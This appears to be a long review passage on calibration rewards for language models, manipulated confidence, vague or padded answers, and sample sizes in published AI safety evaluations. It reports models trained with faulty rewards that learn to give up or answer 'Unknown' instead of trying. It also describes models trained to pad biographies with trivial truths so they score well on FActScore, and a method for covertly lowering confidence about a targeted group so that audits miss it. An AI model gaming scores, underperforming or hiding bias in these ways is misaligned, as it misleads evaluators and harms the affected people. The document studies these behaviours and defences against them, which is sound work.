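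A large enough bonus for right answers keeps a proper score from rewarding wrong ones, provided the score's penalties have a limit. The logarithmic score's penalties have no limit, so it can still reward wrong answers, as Damani and colleagues point out. Tan and colleagues avoid this by limiting how low the confidence can go. Their models state a whole number from 0 to 100, which the program converts to a probability of at least 1 in 202. This limits the logarithmic penalty to about 5.3, so a bonus of that size for a right answer is enough.

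Tan and colleagues also prove that a reward passes in the weak form if it averages the scores from tests in which abstaining earns 0 and wrong answers lose more points as the threshold rises. In each of those tests, a better chance of being right never lowers the best expected score, so it can't lower the average either.

### What happened when researchers used the faulty rewards

Tan and colleagues trained three small models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B. The clearest results come from HotpotQA-Modified. Each question originally had ten passages, two of them relevant, and the researchers removed two of the ten. Easy questions keep both relevant passages, medium ones keep one, and hard ones keep neither, so the model has to answer those from memory. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are sets of mathematics problems.

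The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 3B was right after training with each reward.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | BigMath | DeepMath-103K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 67.4% | 42.4% |
| 1 point + Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 66.8% | 40.6% |
| 1 point + doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 67.1% | almost 0 |
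| 1 point + logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 63.4% | almost 0 |
| 1 point + logarithmic score, scaled down | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 66.6% | 43.3% |
| Brier or logarithmic score alone | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the doubled Brier score reduced the model's right answers by more than half on hard questions and by about a sixth on easy ones. This matches the arithmetic, because more of the hard questions fall below the 50% break-even point.

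The loss on easy questions, where the model had everything it needed, is harder to excuse than its performance on the hard questions, where "not enough information" is a reasonable reply when both relevant passages are missing.

Giving up did earn more under the doubled reward. Based on the published accuracy and Brier scores, the model trained with that reward would get 0.049 points per question, compared with 0.009 for the RLCR model, even though it answered only 29% of the questions correctly and the RLCR model answered 42%.

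The model that gave up also looked better calibrated than the RLCR model, with an average Brier penalty of 0.12 compared with 0.20. The model trained on the Brier score alone looked best, with a penalty of 0.0001, because it almost never answered correctly and reported almost no confidence in its answers. An evaluator who checked only calibration would rank the three models in reverse order of usefulness.

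All of this can happen without any intention to deceive. In one example the researchers chose as an illustration, the model attempted a question eight times near the end of training with the doubled reward. In six attempts it gave replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and in the other two it answered "Hog" with confidences of 60% and 70%. An "Unknown" earns about 0. A guess at 60% confidence earns 0.68 if it is right and −0.72 if it is wrong, so such guesses lose points on average unless they are right more than about 51% of the time. Training therefore makes "Unknown" more common on harder questions. The prompt told the model to maximise its score but didn't give the formula, and the same adjustment would occur in a model that had no idea how the scoring worked.

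### An incentive that training doesn't always find

On BigMath, the doubled Brier score did almost no harm, even though giving up on the hardest problems would have scored higher there too. On the hardest third, the model was right 32% of the time and averaged about −0.10 points per problem. Replying "Unknown" to all of them would have scored about 0, but the model hadn't learned to do this. Ordinary HotpotQA, with all ten passages, also showed only a small loss.

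The other two models gave mixed results. On the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen 3 4B abstained 6% of the time after training for right answers only and 53% after training with the doubled Brier score. For Gemma 4, the figures were 0.3% and 67%. A language model identified the abstentions, and a second judge found even higher rates for the doubled reward. When trained with the logarithmic reward, however, Gemma 4 kept trying to answer, although it was right on only 42% of the questions overall, well below the 65% break-even point. Qwen 3 4B didn't give up on DeepMath-103K under either faulty reward. It was right on about 70% to 80% of those problems, so giving up would rarely have increased its reward.

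A developer could easily miss the problem because accuracy still rose during training. Qwen 3 4B answered 31% of the HotpotQA-Modified questions correctly before reinforcement learning and 37% after training with the doubled reward. The problem is visible only in comparison with the copy trained for right answers, which reached 44%. An outside evaluator normally couldn't make that comparison, because they would see only one model.

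Even a reward that passes the best-effort test may give a model little incentive to try. With RLCR, an honest attempt at a question with a 10% chance of success earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0.1 under the usual reward. This may help explain why Qwen 3 4B still abstained on 25% of the hard questions after RLCR training. Among safe rewards, the largest loss in accuracy came with one that gives about half as much as RLCR for attempts unlikely to succeed. Qwen 2.5 3B reached only 26% on DeepMath-103K with it, compared with 42% when trained only for right answers. Tan and colleagues suggest that such rewards slow training because the model produces fewer right answers to learn from.

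### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with varying numbers of relevant passages. They asked it to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence. They also tested the model on six other datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error, for which 0 is best.

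| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 1 point for a right answer | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. On the other datasets, calibration error was less than half that of the model trained for right answers but still averaged 21 points. An evaluator testing a model on a new subject therefore can't assume its confidence is accurate just because its developer used a sound reward.

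The second model in the table is a separate classifier that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. It did nearly as well, so useful confidence figures don't have to come from the model being tested. However, this approach requires training and running another large model.

The reward affected calibration more than the request to reason about uncertainty did. Adding that request to the prompt for the model trained only for right answers lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model's prompt raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09.

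On mathematics, RLCR was again about as accurate as the usual reward (72.7% compared with 72.9%) and reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Showing the model 500 written analyses of uncertainty before reinforcement learning improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR.

### Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues wanted a model that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold set by the user. They first put a random threshold in each training prompt and penalized wrong answers by the amount matching that threshold. The threshold had little effect on their model, Qwen3-4B, which declined too many problems even at a threshold of 0, where it should answer everything.

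They then had the model state a confidence for each answer and used their threshold-averaged reward, which is the RLCR reward when the weights are equal. They trained on mathematics and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Compared with training for right answers only, this reward cut the calibration error from 0.56 to 0.18. Accuracy was 39.5% instead of 36.1%, a difference too small to mean much with 100 problems.

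GPT-5 had a similar calibration error (0.16) and answered far more of the problems correctly (68%). But the small model's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one of each, the small model assigned more confidence to the right answer about 90% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5. This comparison favours the small model because the researchers trained it for the task and only prompted GPT-5 to state its confidence.

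Some of the improvement carried over to SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. The calibration error fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45. But the small model answered only 6% of those questions correctly, so its stated confidence was still far too high.

Wu and colleagues also tried a confidence estimate that the model doesn't state. Some training algorithms use a second network, the critic, to predict the reward an answer will earn. The critic's predictions had a calibration error of 0.06 on BeyondAIME, lower than that of any stated confidence, but 0.67 on SimpleQA, higher than that of the trained model's stated confidence.

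Training on the whole answer can leave its parts badly calibrated. In one version, the model gave a confidence for each step of a solution, and the reward used their product. A wrong solution with ten steps at 80% each gets an overall confidence of 11%. That is reasonable for the whole solution, but a reader of any single step would see 80%. Using the lowest confidence instead of the product reduced the calibration error for individual steps from 0.31 to 0.26.

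### Collapse into permanent abstention

When Tan and colleagues used the Brier or logarithmic score alone as the reward, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 ended up abstaining on 94% to almost 100% of the questions, because no honest attempt can average more than 0 under either score.

The collapse of Qwen 2.5 3B on DeepMath-103K is more worrying because the developer of such a model might think the reward was sound. With the doubled Brier score, the model's accuracy fell from 16% before reinforcement learning to almost zero. A model with a 16% chance of being right loses an average of about 0.11 points per attempt when it states its confidence honestly, so giving up scores better from the start. The model could have learned to solve 53% of the easiest third of the problems, as the copy trained for right answers did, and many attempts at those problems would then have scored better than giving up. But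 a model that always gives up produces no right answers for the algorithm to reinforce, so it probably can't recover.

A high penalty for wrong answers can have the same effect even when the model doesn't state its confidence, as it did in Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model. A penalty that is right for a finished medical chatbot may be too high for a model that is just starting to learn.

A training run can fail even when the reward is sound. When Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on BigMath, training broke down under both safe and faulty rewards, which they attribute to the algorithm.

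### A safe reward can still tilt the reports

Models learn imperfectly even from a proper score. Some rewards penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues built a range of such rewards, all of which pass the best-effort test.

On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 3B overstated its chance of being right by an average of 32 points when trained for right answers only, and by 2 points when trained with RLCR. Of two other safe rewards, one led it to overstate by 4 points and the other to understate by 4, with almost the same accuracy. A developer that would benefit from a slightly unsure model could choose the reward that led to understatement and truthfully call it proper. An evaluator would have to measure the bias on questions with known answers, because its size can't be worked out from the formula alone.

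### From small models to frontier models

All the trained models in these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, and Tan and colleagues ran at most 500 training steps in the experiments they evaluated. If a reward function scores failure higher than an honest attempt, it does so for a frontier model too. The experiments show that ordinary training can teach a model to exploit this, but not how often this would happen in a much larger model.

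Larger models could be more or less likely to give deliberately wrong answers. A stronger model is right more often, so fewer questions fall below the break-even point. But developers have little reason to keep training on questions that a model already gets right every time, and harder questions bring the problem back. Damani and colleagues expect larger models to be especially prone to the behaviour when the reward covers only calibration. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when it appears, and their mixed results follow no simple rule. These experiments also don't show whether any frontier developer uses a faulty reward.

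A model may also state low confidence because it misunderstands the scale. In some of Tan and colleagues' runs, Qwen 2.5 3B settled on a confidence of about 10 out of 100 and stayed there for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. In one reply, it explained that its answer came directly from one of the passages, then gave a confidence of 10. The researchers think it mistook the scale for one from 0 to 10. They discarded those runs and retrained the models, and the problem mostly didn't return.

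## Manufactured low confidence and deliberately vague answers

The faulty rewards in the previous section unintentionally taught models to give up. A company could also make a model unsure on purpose, and only about certain people. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that doesn't want to lend to a particular group. Rejecting them openly could bring a discrimination case, so the lender trains its model to report low confidence for them and sends every "uncertain" application to a slow review with extra demands. Many applicants give up, and the regulator sees few rejections.

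### Making a model unsure about chosen people

Rabanser and colleagues prove that someone who controls a neural network can add neurons that change its confidence for a chosen range of inputs and leave every other output unchanged. For a more practical demonstration, called Mirage, they trained a model normally on most inputs. On the chosen inputs, they trained it to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, with a slight preference for the right one. The model still gives the right label, so an accuracy check doesn't reveal the lowered confidence.

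They tested this on artificial data and four real datasets. The tasks were to classify pictures (CIFAR-100), estimate a person's age group from a photo (UTKFace), predict whether a borrower will repay (Credit) and predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 (Adult). The last column of the table covers only answers with confidence close to the researchers' target.

| Dataset | Targeted inputs | Share of data | Average calibration error before | After | Error at the targeted confidence |
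|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Willow trees | 1% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 |
| UTKFace | White men | 23% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Credit | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Adult | Married, in professional jobs | 8% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 |

Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on every dataset, both overall and on the targeted inputs.

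The method also works on models that predict a number and a standard deviation. In one test, the real standard deviation in the chosen range was between about 0.2 and 0.35, and the researchers trained the model towards reporting 2.

### An audit that keeps the model secret

An auditor could detect this by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. But the lender won't want to hand over its model, and if it only sends a list of confidence figures, it could make them up. Rabanser and colleagues propose using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure by which one party convinces another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The audit has five steps:

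1. The provider commits to a model. The commitment hides the model's parameters but prevents the provider from changing them later.
2. The provider runs a set of reference cases with known answers through the model, and proves that the outputs came from the committed model.
3. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 50% to 60%, and adds up the stated confidence and the number of right answers in each bin. The auditor can check these sums without seeing them.
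4. It proves whether the gap between average confidence and accuracy is below a public limit in every bin.
5. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The audit covers only the committed model, so customers would need a similar proof that their own results came from it.

Checking every bin matters because the average can hide the problem. The paper suggests that an auditor might tolerate an average calibration error of 0.01 to 0.03. With a limit of 0.03, the manipulated Credit and Adult models would pass, while the unmanipulated CIFAR-100 and UTKFace models would fail. A more careful provider could raise the average error even less. Willows make up 1% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, so lower confidence on them could raise the average error by at most 0.02. Most of the observed rise must have come from other pictures, where retraining presumably also changed the model's confidence.

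A limit for each bin is harder to set because some bins contain few cases. If an honest model gives 20 answers with 75% confidence, its accuracy on them will typically be about 10 points off by chance, which is as large as the error in the manipulated Adult model. Models can also be badly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of manipulation.

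A provider can make the manipulation harder to detect by lowering confidence less, but this makes the manipulation less useful. With a much milder version on UTKFace, the error at the targeted confidence fell from 0.33 to 0.09. However, the confidence scores for white men overlapped with everyone else's by 91%, so the provider could hardly have used low confidence to single them out.

The audit is fast for small models. On a laptop, it took 0.42 seconds per case for Credit and 0.73 for Adult, or about one hour and two hours for the full reference sets. For UTKFace, the researchers estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photo. At that rate, the 4,741 reference photos would take 18 days and about 6 terabytes, even though the UTKFace model is far smaller than a modern language model.

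The main weakness is that the reference cases must include the people the provider has targeted. The 9,000 cases for Credit contain only about 194 of them. Detection became less reliable as the researchers removed targeted cases from the reference data, and with none left, the models looked only slightly underconfident. An auditor doesn't know whom to look for, so it needs a large and varied reference set. The provider could supply the data more cheaply, but it could also leave out the people it targeted.

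Calibration is an incomplete test even with good reference data, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out. This happened with the earlier model that always reported 70% confidence.

### Answers too vague to be wrong

A language model can also be vague without stating a confidence level. If someone asks when Barack Obama was born, "August 4, 1961", "1961" and "in the twentieth century" are all true answers. If the grader accepts any true answer, the last one is the safest.

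*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduces GRANOLA QA, a way of grading answers at several levels of detail. Its dataset has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 acceptable answers each, ordered from specific to general. For Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A language model wrote the more general answers, and some are so uninformative that a model could give them without knowing anything about the subject. For example, when the question is which music label represents Sarah Buxton, one accepted answer is "a music label". A manual check of 124 questions found this kind of flaw in about 6% of them.

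How strictly a grader treats vague answers can change which model scores higher. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer each SimpleQA question 100 times, then used GPT-4o to write increasingly vague claims that covered more of those answers. Llama's accuracy eventually exceeded GPT-4o's published 38.2%, but the researchers had told the grader not to penalise less specific answers, so the comparison doesn't show that Llama has more factual knowledge.

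They also trained a model to rewrite claims to meet a required confidence level. At a moderate level, it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994". At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate". The first rewrite is useful, but the second tells the reader almost nothing, and a fact-checker would struggle to refute it.

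Graders can partly guard against vague answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tells graders to accept a more general answer only if it still answers the question accurately. But the grader must judge how much detail the question requires.

A hedged answer such as "She may have been born in 1958" can't be wrong, whatever the year was. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme point out that readers can't tell what probability "likely" or "I guess" represents in a model's answer. An evaluator can ask for a percentage instead and score it with a proper scoring rule.

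### Padding a reply with trivial truths

Evaluators often score long replies by factual precision. A program splits the reply into individual claims, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score.

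They trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to exploit this. The table shows scores for biographies on FActScore, a popular measure of factual precision, with and without their correction.

| Model | FActScore | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
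| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the correction, GPT-2 scored far higher than a normal Mistral model by saying almost nothing.

CORE chooses which claims to count before the fact-checking begins. If one claim follows from another, it keeps only one of them. It also gives each claim a weight of −log P, where P is the probability that the claim is true given only obvious facts such as "this is a person". A claim with a probability of 99% has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6. CORE then keeps the set of claims with the greatest total weight and can drop obvious ones.

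The correction also lowers the scores of some honest answers. On medical questions, Mistral's score for normal answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, though its score when trained to state the obvious fell much further, from 83.6% to 4.2%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues caution that CORE doesn't stop every way of inflating a score.

### Training that rewards filler

Padding can also appear when a developer trains a model to be more factual. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that training for factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge preferred the resulting answers in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a reward for detail further raised both precision and the number of supported facts, but the preference rate fell to 36.9%. The answers had filled up with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for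 relevance reduced this padding.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained this method and four others. They give the main part of its reward as

supported claims / (1 + all claims)

A reply with 8 supported claims out of 10 gets a reward of 0.73. If the model adds 20 true but irrelevant claims, the reward rises to 0.90. The full reward includes a term for relevance, but Amatya and colleagues found it had little influence, and longer runs of filler still correlated with higher rewards.

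About two fifths of the long replies contained filler, whichever method the researchers had used. A language model then filtered out the irrelevant claims, which lowered factual precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. These figures probably overstate the problem, because when two people checked the filter, they found it was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

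The reward also didn't visibly increase padding in this experiment. Biographies from the model trained with it contained about 1.1 supported but irrelevant claims each, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. The training was much shorter than in the original work, so a full run might still increase padding.

Another method, FAITH, had the opposite effect and reduced long answers to a few words. Its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims each, yet they had the highest factual precision of all the methods. FAITH got 0.04 on a score that also counts the correct and relevant facts in a biography, compared with 0.33 for the untrained model. On general questions, FAITH's precision was 10% if replies without claims counted as zero and 78% if the evaluator left them out.

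### When the vague answer is the honest one

A vague answer often reflects a model's actual uncertainty. Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils was born, and it gave three different dates in 1958. All three dates were wrong but the year was right, so answering "1958" would have been more accurate and would have better reflected the model's uncertainty.

They turned this into a method that samples several answers and reports what they have in common. With ordinary answers, the PaLM 2-M model was wrong on about 50% of the questions. Letting it reply "I don't know" reduced errors to 35–37%, but it declined to answer up to 20% of the questions. The new method made about as few errors while declining only 7%, because 20% of its answers were correct but general, compared with 5% before. This helped most with obscure subjects, where the model could often give a correct general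 answer but not the details.

Removing one unreliable detail can also leave most of an answer intact. In 2023, Google's Bard chatbot claimed in a demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. It hadn't, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) note in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that Bard could have said only that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets.

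The method splits a reply into claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For every doubtful claim, the model writes a series of more general versions and rates those too. A program then picks the most specific version above a chosen confidence threshold, and the model reassembles the reply. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, this lowered a summary measure of errors across different levels of detail by 36% for GPT-5.2 on biographies, and by 21% on average for five models. People and language models generally preferred the revised replies to the originals, so the lost detail mostly didn't make the replies less useful.

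Simply asking a model to be less specific works badly, as stating a threshold for abstention did. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, told Mistral 7B to include only information it was 90% confident in. Only 3.8% of its biographies were at least 90% correct, compared with 5.5% without that instruction. Training the model on biographies with the least certain facts removed raised the figure to 12.6%. When Jiang, Liu and Van Durme asked a model to make its claims vaguer, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", whatever level of confidence they required.

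### Scoring correctness and detail together

Rewarding only correctness encourages vagueness, while accepting only the most specific answer encourages guessing. GRANOLA QA avoids both by reporting two scores. One records whether the answer matches at any level of specificity, and the other gives full credit for the most specific level and less for each more general one.

Suppose credit halves at each step from town to county to country, and two models are asked where Fiona Lewis was born. The first has a 90% chance of naming the right town, 95% for the county and 99% for the country. The second has chances of 20%, 60% and 95%.

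| Answer | Credit if right | Expected score, knowledgeable model | Expected score, unsure model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A town | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| A county | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| A country | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

If only correctness counted, both models would score highest by naming the country. With these credits, the knowledgeable model loses almost half its score if it names the county instead of the town, while the unsure model raises its score by doing so. If each wrong answer also lost the model 1 point, the unsure model should name the country, and the knowledgeable one should still name the town.

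The evaluator has to choose how fast credit falls as answers become more general. If it halves at each level, an answer one level more general is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the chance of being right. If credit fell to a tenth at each level, the unsure model would score best by guessing a town.

Goren and colleagues measure detail without fixed levels, by how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

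information = 1 − log(number of people the claim fits) / log(number of all people)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, "born in England" 0.28, and "is a person" 0. If half the people in the database were born in the twentieth century, stating that about someone would score only 0.04. Gong and colleagues instead count the facts in a reply, so "is a person" counts as much as an exact date of birth.

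Neither approach checks whether the information is relevant. A reply can get a high information score by giving precise facts about the wrong subject, and some of the comparison methods Goren and colleagues tested added facts that weren't in the original reply. Other measures define in advance what an answer needs. *SCORE* (2026), which deals with questions about hazards, checks whether each claim gives the hazard's type, place, time and intensity. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a training reward that requires each part of a reply to be both necessary and correct.

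General answers are also easier to guess. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Russia" because a person's name sounds Russian. If that guess is right 80% of the time and a correct country earns a quarter of a point, the model averages 0.2 points per question without having learned anything about the people. An evaluator could measure how much guessing contributes by testing the model on invented people with similar names, whose birthplaces it can't have learned.

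## Sample sizes and intervals in published AI safety evaluations

When AI developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model and why they decided to release it. The developer typically runs most of these tests itself, chooses how many questions or people to use, sets the limits and judges whether the model is within them. It is therefore evaluating itself, and its own rules determine whether an uncertain result counts for or against releasing the model.

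### A trial with 8 to 10 people per group

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial that tested whether the models would help someone acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. The control group used only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

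Anthropic measured uplift as the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. It released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, which requires stronger security and stronger protection against biological misuse, and Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 Standard.

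Anthropic doesn't explain the ± beside these scores. It could be the standard deviation of individual scores, a 95% margin for the average, or the standard error of the average. The approximate 95% interval for the uplift, calculated here for nine people per group, depends heavily on which one it is.

| Meaning of ± | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.2 to 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
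| 95% margin for the average | 0.9 to 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.5 to 5.3 | 0.8 to 7.6 |

Opus 4's interval extends above 2.8 on every reading, so the model would fail a "pass only if" rule, and uncertainty counted against the developer. Sonnet 4 would pass that rule only on the first reading. Anthropic's verdict on Sonnet 4 may be right even if the trial alone couldn't support it, because Anthropic had other evidence, including Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like an older model.

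A larger trial might have cleared Opus 4. If the true uplift was 2.53 and the ± is a standard deviation, the whole interval would fall below 2.8 with about 120 people per group. Anthropic called its decision to add safeguards precautionary and provisional, and adding them may well have been easier than recruiting 240 people for a two-day trial on planning a biological attack.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, note that the upper limit, five times the control group's 25%, is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached that limit, however dangerous it was. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would also be out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. Ho and Berg still think Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards, because the available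 evidence couldn't rule the danger out.

### Rules in the same card that reward uncertainty

For a test of "creative biology", Anthropic would count a score on par with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 as weak evidence that the new model, Opus 4, was below the next danger level, ASL-4. Opus 4 scored 0.45 ± 0.08 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41 ± 0.10, which Anthropic considered comparable. Wider error margins make any two models look more alike, so a noisy test helps the developer under this rule, though it wouldn't in an equivalence test that set in advance how large a difference still counts as comparable.

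Anthropic didn't draw a strong conclusion from this test. It warned that a series of small increases can cross an important threshold unnoticed, which is a danger when each model only has to resemble the last.

Anthropic reasoned in a similar way about refusals of harmful requests. Opus 4 gave harmless replies to 98.43% (± 0.30%) of them and Sonnet 3.7 to 98.96% (± 0.22%), and Anthropic said the two performed similarly. Opus 4's measured rate of harmful replies was about 50% higher than Sonnet 3.7's. That difference is statistically significant if the ± is a 95% margin, but not if it is a standard error. With the ASL-3 safeguards on, Opus 4 gave harmless replies to 98.76% of the requests.

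Anthropic also tests several snapshots of a model during training and collects the highest scores that any of them achieved. Suppose five snapshots would each solve half of all problems of a certain kind, and their errors are independent. The best of the five would score about 59% on average on a test of 45 problems, compared with about 53% on a test of 450. The noise in a small test therefore makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which works against the developer.

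On the long-form virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, a score above 80% suggested they were needed, and a score in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. A middle range like this keeps an inconclusive result from counting as a pass, provided that the developer does the extra testing.

### Clearing a model with a staff survey

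By November 2025, Anthropic could no longer use some of its automated tests to show that a model was below a capability threshold. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 considers whether the model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks would rule this out, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. Anthropic then relied partly on its employees' opinions.

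Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff, mostly recruited from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool, Claude Code. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. The survey would count towards clearing the model if fewer than half thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's job and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below a factor of three. None thought the model could completely automate the job, and the median estimate was a factor of two (a 100% improvement). Two described the model as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats.

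Under this rule, the survey would have counted in the model's favour even if 8 of the 18 had said it could do the job. One critic who agreed with Anthropic's verdict objected that if even a quarter of the staff said so, that would be strong evidence that the model might be over the threshold. The rule also leaves no margin for sampling error. If 60% of all such users thought the model could replace a junior researcher, fewer than half of a sample of 18 would still say so about 13% of the time.

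The result was far from the limit. None of the 18 people voted yes, so the 95% upper bound on the share of such users who would say yes is about 15%. That calculation treats the 18 as a random sample, which they weren't, and surveying more staff wouldn't correct any bias they all shared. Anthropic described the survey as a new evaluation and expected both it and its thresholds to change.

The biology result was closer to a threshold. In a trial designed by Deloitte, PhD-level experts had four days to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Anthropic had registered in advance that it would treat an uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, as an important signal. The uplift was 1.97 and the average number of critical failures was 5.8. Judging from the other figures, the control group scored about 33.9%, and a score just half a percentage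 point lower would have brought the uplift to 2.

Anthropic's written account of the trial gives neither the group sizes nor an interval for the uplift. With groups as small as those for Opus 4, the interval would easily have included 2. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 hadn't crossed the next threshold for biological weapons, but admitted that this was "less clear" than it would like.

| Test | Sample | Margin in the text | Anthropic's limit | Result | Verdict |
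|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, acquisition trial | 8–10 people per group | ±13 points on scores | Uplift of 2.8 | 2.53 | Not cleared |
| Opus 4, bioweapons knowledge | 33 questions | None | Expert level on 27 | 17 | Below the limit |
| Opus 4, creative biology | Not given | ±0.08 | On par with 0.41 | 0.45 | Weak evidence for clearing |
| Opus 4.5, staff survey | 18 people | None | Half of respondents | 0 | Cleared |
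| Opus 4.5, virology trial | Not given | None | Uplift of 2 | 1.97 | Cleared |

Opus 4.5 passed at 1.5% below its limit, although Opus 4 had not passed at 10% below a different limit. Anthropic had reasons for treating them differently. It considered the limit for Opus 4.5 highly conservative, since a single critical failure would probably ruin the virus. The danger was also further from what the trial measured, because the next threshold concerned help for a state weapons programme. But nobody could have predicted from the two limits alone that only the model nearer its limit would pass.

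### From fixed limits to overall judgements

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at that time allowed a release under ordinary safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. An interval could help show how far away the model was. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had also committed to pausing development if a model reached a new level without the matching safeguards, so failing to rule out a threshold could lead to a very expensive pause.

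Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. According to the news report *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the company had hoped that thresholds fixed in advance would coordinate action across the industry, but it ran into what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Fixed thresholds work badly for results like the 1.97 in the virology trial.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes Risk Reports central to its process and includes provisions for their external review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other claims, that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) is low, and that severe unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". It then assesses the overall risk. One section contains Claude's own review of that assessment, so the evaluated system now also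 comments on its developer's uncertainty.

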